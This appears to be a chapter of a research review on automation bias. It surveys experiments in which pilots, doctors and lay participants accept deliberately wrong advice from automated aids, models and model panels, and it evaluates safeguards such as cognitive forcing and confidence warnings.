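A reviewer can improve on an ensemble only by noticing when its output is wrong. Field trials rarely show how often reviewers notice errors, because often nobody learns the right answer. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many people accept them.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a judge sets bail because of a score based on somebody else's court record. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst studies only the top 30 countries on a risk list and overlooks clear signs of a coming massacre in the country ranked 60th. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen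 Mosier and her colleagues. They attribute both errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means looking at the output instead of the evidence.

A reviewer can accept a wrong output without being biased. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and she knows nothing else about the case, her best policy is to follow it every time. A fair test of automation bias therefore has to give people some way to discover the error.

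### A simulated flight with a faulty assistant

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

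Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It showed messages the experimenters had programmed, not predictions from a model. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
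|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Only one student rejected all six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

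The aid still improved performance overall. The 1999 article's abstract states that people without the aid did better, but in Skitka's report they did better only on the events where the aid failed. The aid alone was right on 88 events, so the students who used it did better than unaided students (augmentation) but hardly better than the aid (almost no synergy).

Whether such an aid helps depends on how often it fails. People gave about 13 more correct responses per 100 events when the aid was right, and about 52 fewer per 100 when it failed. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful if it failed on about one event in five, assuming people kept trusting it as much.

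Trained pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers' own accounts of whether they checked an output.

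### Why do people stop checking?

Checking takes effort, and it finds fewer errors as a system gets better. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a defendant's score against the court file, and checking catches half of the errors. If 20 per cent of scores are wrong, a reviewer finds on average one error for every 100 minutes of checking. If 2 per cent are wrong, she needs 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Checking less can then be reasonable, but each error she misses does as much harm as before.

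Other research fits this explanation. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites evidence that people cross-check information less often when they have an automated system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an output more when it is harder to verify.

But the effort of checking can't fully explain the flight results, because the students only had to glance at a gauge on the same screen. Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't explain them either, because the aid announced 94 per cent of events and the average estimate among the students who used it was 81 per cent.

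Anchoring can mislead people even when they check a model's output. If a judge thinks about the case but moves her estimate halfway towards a wrong score, her estimate still contains part of the model's error.

A third explanation is shared responsibility. People often make less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka suggests that they may treat a computer as another member of the team. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility missed more events (correlation 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). But they reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

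In a second experiment, Skitka had two people share the job of monitoring the screen. These crews made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their use of the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. But assigning pilots to conditions that held them more accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to feel accountable.

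### Counting right answers that turn wrong

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to record a person's answer, show them wrong advice and see whether a right answer becomes wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with a neural network's estimate. An answer counted as right if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

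In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the network, the expert switched to the network's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, which is within the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier medical review found.

In many of the 560 assessments, this error could not have occurred, because the network was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If the expert was right and the network wrong in, say, 150 assessments, then wrong advice overturned the expert's answer in 25 per cent of them. Studies can seem to disagree because they use different denominators. The students in the flight experiment followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, but this affected only 4 per cent of all events.

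Some of the 38 experts might have changed their answers without any advice. An expert who estimates 24 per cent could easily say 26 two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the network to show how often that happens.

The network also reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, a benefit that the count leaves out. Their switches at the 25 per cent threshold still did slightly more harm than good.

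The same data give an estimate of anchoring. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, sees advice of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true value is 22 per cent, she has also crossed the threshold and changed a right answer to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate the average weights, which were 0.44 for the network's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own. When a countdown limited the experts to ten seconds per image, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50.

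Wrong switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, with 19 in each condition. In those cases, the final answers were off by 28 percentage points under time pressure and by 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. More experienced experts relied less on the network.

### What does wrong advice do to doctors?

Experience also made a difference in a 2023 study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated the product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

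| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the benefit of right ones. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly without suggestions. Then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, which together make up the 60-point difference in the table. A study needs a condition without advice to separate the two effects.

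*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated system, with or without warnings of possible mistakes. Correct warnings reduced the number of prescribing errors that students missed by 38 to 47 per cent compared with no warnings, depending on task difficulty. Incorrect support increased that number by 25 to 33 per cent. The students also accepted more than half of the false alerts.

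Doctors make the same kind of error in practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references as well as recommendations from ChatGPT, a very complex model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three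 of the six cases.

Independent physicians graded the participating physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which participants' first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent.

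The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, and about twice as large if the errors did not affect the three other cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, which would also have diluted the effect. But both groups had recommendations, so part of the difference is again the benefit of good advice. The trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped.

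### Do people learn that a system is wrong?

Doctors could in principle notice that a system is unreliable by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that gave physicians this chance. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

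The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians gave it to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

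The physicians' own decisions made the classification look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the others got the drug. To see the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. A court that detains everyone with a high risk score has a worse version of this problem, because it never sees how any of them would have behaved on release.

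The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used an ineffective drug. In both groups, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for them and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. Because both groups recovered at the same rate, overall recovery rates could no longer make the classification look right. The physicians may have counted how many treated patients recovered, which was about twice as many in the "highly sensitive" group, and overlooked how many recovered without treatment.

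The task was artificial, since doctors in practice know more about their patients. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, and many may have assumed so. But the results are a reason to doubt that reviewers will discover a bad model through ordinary experience.

Deliberate research can fail too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge a language model's answers to difficult questions. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In one of two experiments, they could search the web to verify its answers. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

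Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is a likely reason. Someone who begins with the model's answer may look for evidence that supports it and stop after finding some. A record that a reviewer spent ten minutes on a case therefore doesn't show that she tested the model's output fairly.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

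Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the drop in performance that Qazi and colleagues found after wrong advice from ChatGPT isn't necessarily automation bias. Neither that trial nor the radiology study can settle this, because both varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from.

An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning doctors to three groups. Two groups would get the same wrong suggestions in the same words, but one would be told that they came from a model and the other that they came from an experienced colleague, with both sources described as equally accurate. The third group would get no suggestions. Suppose the doctors without suggestions get 75 per cent of cases right, those told of a colleague get 62 per cent and those told of a model get 58 per cent. The wrong advice would then have lowered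 accuracy by 17 points in the model group, and only 4 of those points would have come from the belief that a machine gave the advice.

The evidence is mixed on whether the source of advice matters. Vinas and colleagues based their experiments on an earlier one that did not describe the classification as the work of AI. Its participants, who were members of the public, were misled in much the same way, as the objection predicts. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice, and another study in which they moved about 45 per cent of the way towards advice from an algorithm. This suggests that the source matters, although the studies used different tasks.

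The flight experiment is not decisive either. The students followed the aid over gauges they knew to be more reliable, but the gauges were also machines. The students may have followed the aid because it gave instructions, whereas they had to interpret the gauges.

The answer affects which remedy a hospital should choose. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, a course on the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem, because doctors would also need to resist a colleague's wrong suggestion.

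### The opposite error

People also reject good outputs. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to refuse advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Some experiments find that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's, even when the algorithm makes fewer. Others find that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation.

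People often make too little use of good advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that people with an automated aid usually perform between their own unaided level and that of the aid, even when the aid is much better than they are, and suggests that some of them trust the aid too little. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Campagner and colleagues found the same reluctance among clinicians in the studies they analysed.

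Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions when they overrode a simple model. Reviewers can also partly accept an output but adjust it too far, as some of the sales forecasters did when they raised reasonable forecasts.

People also discount advice from other people, so none of this proves that they distrust algorithms in particular. A test for algorithm aversion has to compare sources of advice, just as a test for automation bias does.

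In yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer beats the model only if more than half of her overrides are right, and this gets harder as the model gets better. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, r the share of its right outputs that the reviewer rejects, and c the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects. The condition is then

c / r > a / (1 − a)

To beat a model that is right in 80 per cent of cases, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong output as to reject a right one. If the model is right in 95 per cent of cases, she must be more than 19 times as likely. The students in the flight experiment responded correctly on 47 per cent of the events where the aid failed and incorrectly on 6 per cent of those where it was right. Their ratio of about 8.3 was just above the 7.3 they needed to beat the aid.

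Making reviewers more suspicious can therefore lower accuracy even if they catch more of the model's errors. For example, if a model is right in 95 per cent of cases, and a reviewer corrects 20 per cent of its wrong outputs and rejects 1 per cent of its right ones, together they are right 95.05 per cent of the time. If a warning about automation bias makes the reviewer correct 40 per cent of the wrong outputs but reject 4 per cent of the right ones, accuracy falls to 93.2 per cent, because in every 100 cases she corrects 2 errors and introduces 3.8.

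## Do simple models and multiple models protect reviewers from automation bias?

A reviewer who doubts every output may reject too many correct ones, so she needs something that makes her doubt the wrong ones in particular. If a model is simple enough for her to read, she may see why its output doesn't fit the case. She may also take disagreement among several models as a warning to look more closely.

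Experiments give little support to the idea that simple models or multiple models protect reviewers from automation bias. People who could see a model's formula corrected its large mistakes no better than people who couldn't, and sometimes worse. People were more likely to keep their own answers, right or wrong, when models disagreed, and they accepted more wrong advice when models agreed.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

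In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, most of them with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Those with a model also saw the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model varied. Some saw its formula, while others saw a black box that gave only the prediction. The model used either all eight facts or just the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and both versions were about equally accurate.

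The two-fact model is as simple as a points score. It starts from a constant and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It doesn't use the number of bedrooms, so it overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms by adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three.

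People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they didn't make better use of them. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, although the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a black box did. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups' estimates were about equally far from the prediction, but those who saw a formula made larger errors about the actual price. People with no model did best on that apartment but worst on the ordinary ones.

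A second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices. The results were nearly the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

### Why did the formula get in the way?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people shown a formula may overlook an odd layout because of information overload, since the formula gives them more to read. Anchoring may have added to the problem, because each person's guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen. People who knew the formula could work out the inflated price and anchor on it. People with a black box guessed too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. This lower guess may have pulled their final estimate in the right direction.

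In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that they would get any advice, then revised their estimates. This time, people with a formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people with a black box. Both explanations fit this result, since participants could notice the odd layouts first and anchored on their own estimates.

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. It used only the two-fact model, and its 800 participants didn't have to guess the model's predictions. For half of them, a message beside each odd apartment pointed out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula once again corrected the model less than people with a black box, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, both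 groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because the message also contained a hint about the model's weakness. That hint would have helped someone who had noticed the third bathroom but trusted the formula to price it correctly. The result also shows that the problem can arise with a formula of only two items, about as short as the bail score.

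The participants were members of the public doing one kind of task, and a judge or doctor might be quicker to notice an unusual case. There is little evidence so far that being able to see how a model works makes people more accurate in other tasks. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked had an average error of 109 when forecasting demand for bikes, compared with 116 for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

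Readability did help the researchers, who could see from the $350,000 weight which apartments the model would misprice and used this to design the test. Rudin's team benefited similarly in its work on New York's power grid. A readable formula may therefore be more useful to people who check a model in advance than to a reviewer deciding one case.

Knowing a simple model's formula may also make it harder for people to form an independent first judgement. In a pilot study, people estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who knew the two-fact formula gave first estimates closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. A judge who knows a points score by heart could likewise use it in her first judgement, which would then repeat some of the score's errors.

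### Panels of one, three and five trees

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) most directly tests whether several models protect people from wrong advice. Its 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, made yes-or-no predictions about 50 people. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again.

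The advisers were individual decision trees from a random forest. The researchers chose trees that were right about exactly 35 of the 50 people, or 70 per cent, but often disagreed about individuals. Participants gave an answer, saw the predictions of one, three or five trees in turn, and then gave a final answer. With each prediction they saw a short explanation, which a language model wrote from the three facts that had contributed most to the prediction. They never saw the trees themselves, so the experiment tested advice from several models but not the effect of being able to read those models.

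Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time on average. In two of the three tasks, participants gave better final answers with three advisers than with one. Accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent for income, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent for dating. There was no significant difference for reoffending. Even with three advisers, the typical participant in the dating task did slightly worse than any of the trees would have done alone.

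Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. This doesn't show that five are worse than three, because each group had only about 30 people and the gain from five in the dating task was just short of statistical significance.

The table shows what happened when a participant's first answer differed from the advice. With three trees, the advice is the majority's prediction.

| Task | Advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice |
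|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One tree | 49% | 59% |
| | Three trees, one dissenting | 60% | 46% |
| | Three trees, unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Reoffending | One tree | 73% | 36% |
| | Three trees, one dissenting | 75% | 31% |
| | Three trees, unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Dating | One tree | 56% | 42% |
| | Three trees, one dissenting | 65% | 37% |
| | Three trees, unanimous | 32% | 59% |

In the income task, people kept a right answer only 21 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60 per cent when one tree dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter can reduce the pressure to conform. But most of the difference seems to come from unanimity. Compared with a single wrong tree, a unanimously wrong panel lowered the share of people who kept a right answer by 24 to 31 percentage points, while a wrong majority with one dissenter raised it by only 2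 to 11 points.

Dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. When their first answer differed from the majority's, their final answer was right 47 to 51 per cent of the time with a dissenter and 53 to 57 per cent without one. Participants mostly relied less on the advice in general and became little better at telling right advice from wrong.

These percentages are rough because each person saw only a few panels that were unanimous and wrong, so individual rates varied widely. The researchers also didn't randomly assign cases to be unanimous or split, and the trees probably disagreed more often on hard cases.

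The evidence that one dissenter helps is weaker for panels of five trees. In the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it 20 per cent of the time when all five trees were wrong, and 51 per cent when one tree dissented from the wrong majority. In the reoffending task, a dissenter lowered the share from 58 to 50 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the trees split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first answers in any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion.

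The participants were online workers doing short tasks for modest pay, so a judge might be better at resisting a unanimous panel. The explanations may also have made the advice more persuasive than a score alone, since a language model can write a fluent reason for a wrong prediction. No group received the predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much difference the explanations made.

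### How often is a unanimous verdict wrong?

People who trust a unanimous panel more than a single model are right to do so if the models err independently. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the formula. If K independent models are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, then

chance that a unanimous verdict is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^K)

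If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent. They therefore agree in 37 per cent of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong about 7 per cent of the time (2.7/37).

Now suppose that in half of all cases the models all give the same answer, perhaps because they rely on the same fact, and that in the other half they err independently. Each model is still right 70 per cent of the time. The chances become

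all three right = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.5215

all three wrong = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635

The models now agree in 68.5 per cent of cases, and they are wrong in about 24 per cent of those (0.1635/0.685). That is only a little better than one model's 30 per cent error rate. In 2,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

| | Independent errors | Same answer in half of all cases |
|---|---|---|
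| All three right | 686 | 1,043 |
| All three wrong | 54 | 327 |
| Split, majority right | 882 | 441 |
| Split, majority wrong | 378 | 189 |

A reviewer can't tell from a unanimous verdict whether the models reached it independently. Models that share their errors agree far more often, and she may take this agreement as a sign of quality. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if an organisation still sees unusually few split verdicts after allowing for easy cases and differences in the models' accuracy, the models may depend on one another.

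Checking only the cases on which models disagree is also less useful when the models share errors. With independent errors, 378 of the majority's 432 mistakes (88 per cent) occur in those cases, compared with only 189 of 516 (37 per cent) with shared errors. A reviewer who accepted every unanimous prediction would then miss the other 327 mistakes.

Adding models can make the problem worse. With five independent models, a unanimous verdict would be wrong 1.4 per cent of the time. If the models all give the same answer in half of the cases and err independently in the rest, it would be wrong 26 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with three models. Five models that err independently all agree less often than three do, so a unanimous verdict is more likely to come from the half of cases where they always give the same answer. Researchers call this the paradox of unanimity.

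In experiments cited by Sasahara and colleagues, individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. The trees in the panel experiment were all trained on the same 500 records, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it looked.

A split verdict, on the other hand, can look less reliable than it is. In both columns of the table, a two-to-one majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single model. A reviewer who would be right in only 64 per cent of those cases would do better to follow the majority.

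### Disagreement lowers trust in right advice too

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found a similar problem when they gave people a second opinion. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a neural network that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another person's judgement of each review. Those who did accepted the network's wrong advice less often but rejected its right advice more often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI model.

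Lu and colleagues think the benefit was limited because the second opinion often disagreed with the network when the network was right. In the group with the most disagreement, the second opinion differed from the network on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The network was wrong about only five, so at least nine of those disagreements were false alarms. To give a reviewer a useful warning, a second model would have to disagree mainly when the first one is wrong.

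### Splitting one model's advice by data source

An organisation can also break one model's advice into parts and show reviewers whether the parts agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1, a very complex language model, gave one verdict from the photographs, one from the specifications and an overall verdict from both. Half of the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the other half saw all three.

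The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right, but participants treated it as though it did.

| | Overall verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden, all cars | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice overridden, separate verdicts agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
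| Wrong advice overridden, separate verdicts disagree | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Right advice accepted, separate verdicts agree | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Right advice accepted, separate verdicts disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% |

Showing people the separate verdicts made them override wrong advice less often when the verdicts agreed, and made almost no difference when the verdicts disagreed. People overrode wrong advice somewhat more often when the verdicts disagreed, even if they couldn't see the disagreement, perhaps because those errors were easier to spot. That comparison is uncertain because it rests on only eight wrongly judged cars of each kind.

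The panel experiment and the split-advice experiment both suggest that visible agreement weakens people's resistance to wrong advice. In the panel experiment, when one of three trees disagreed with a wrong majority, people resisted the wrong advice slightly better than when it came from a single tree. Mishra and colleagues found no such benefit from disagreement in the split-advice experiment. There, the disagreement was between two parts of one model's advice, and participants may not have known how to interpret it. In the panel experiment, participants could see that the dissenting tree agreed with their own first answer.

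Accuracy can still rise while people catch fewer errors. In every 100 cases where the separate verdicts agreed, showing them led people to accept about 7 more right verdicts and 3 more wrong ones, a net gain of about 4 correct decisions. Because the language model was right more often than the participants, almost anything that made participants follow the model would have raised their accuracy. The gain would disappear if accepting a wrong verdict were more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it could easily be when the verdict concerns someone's freedom or health.

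The experiment can't show whether people would use disagreement between models if it did predict errors. Disagreement does predict errors in the calculation for three independent models, where the majority is wrong in 30 per cent of split cases and 7 per cent of unanimous ones. Participants also never learned whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't tell how informative agreement or disagreement was.

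## Which safeguards keep reviewers from accepting wrong outputs?

Readable formulas and extra models gave reviewers little protection, so an organisation needs other safeguards. It can make reviewers judge the case before seeing the models' output, attach a warning to doubtful outputs, or change how it tests and schedules reviewers. The law also requires human oversight of many high-stakes systems. Researchers have trialled only a few of these safeguards.

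### Judging first, and other kinds of cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is any step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. A doctor might have to work through a checklist or rule out an alternative diagnosis. When a person reviews a model's outputs, a common form is to have her record her own judgement before seeing any of them, so that she can't anchor on them. If an output then differs from her judgement, she has a reason to look again.

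Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The researchers simulated an AI system and made it wrong on three of every 12 questions. Each time it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph.

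Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed a wrong suggestion. The third row is a rough calculation from the first two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
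|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It also seems to have made them reject more right suggestions. They gained 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong suggestions and lost about 5 on the rest, so the overall gain was small. An organisation might still accept this trade-off if following a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

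The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking reviewers for a first judgement over making them wait. Participants who liked and trusted their version of the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a court that asked its judges which design they preferred could easily pick the less safe one.

On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only those who enjoy mental effort. Their share of right answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. For the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

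### The heart-sound study

Results from medicine are less encouraging. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system, whose type Neely doesn't specify. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50 and finally zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent.

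Since the system was always wrong in the last block, the physicians must have rejected its answer at least 58 per cent of the time. Yet only 12.5 per cent of them volunteered that it had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly. In the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians likewise failed to notice that a drug was completely ineffective.

One group of physicians judged each sound before seeing the system's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the answer first. With so few physicians, the gap may be partly due to chance. The last block was also unusual because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. A first judgement depends on the evidence available, so the mismatch may have misled physicians who committed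 themselves early. Neely adds that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that most real failures are less abrupt.

Cognitive forcing has failed in other studies too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. That task is more like a bail decision than the tasks involving heart sounds or meals are. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

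If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the ensemble's output, the organisation can average the two, using weights from past cases. It can also see how often a reviewer gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The case for asking reviewers to judge first should rest on these benefits, which don't require them to be good at revising their answers, rather than on the claim that they will then handle outputs well.

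### A warning light on each output

A behavioural nudge changes how a choice looks without removing any option. The team that had found AI-trained physicians vulnerable to flawed ChatGPT advice later tested one and reported the results in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the nudge. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a very complex language model, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

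The nudge had two parts. One was a notice of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different developers each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

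- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100 per cent.
- Green meant that all three models were completely confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80 per cent and the three models give ratings of 90, 75 and 60, the light is red because the average rating, 75, is below 80.

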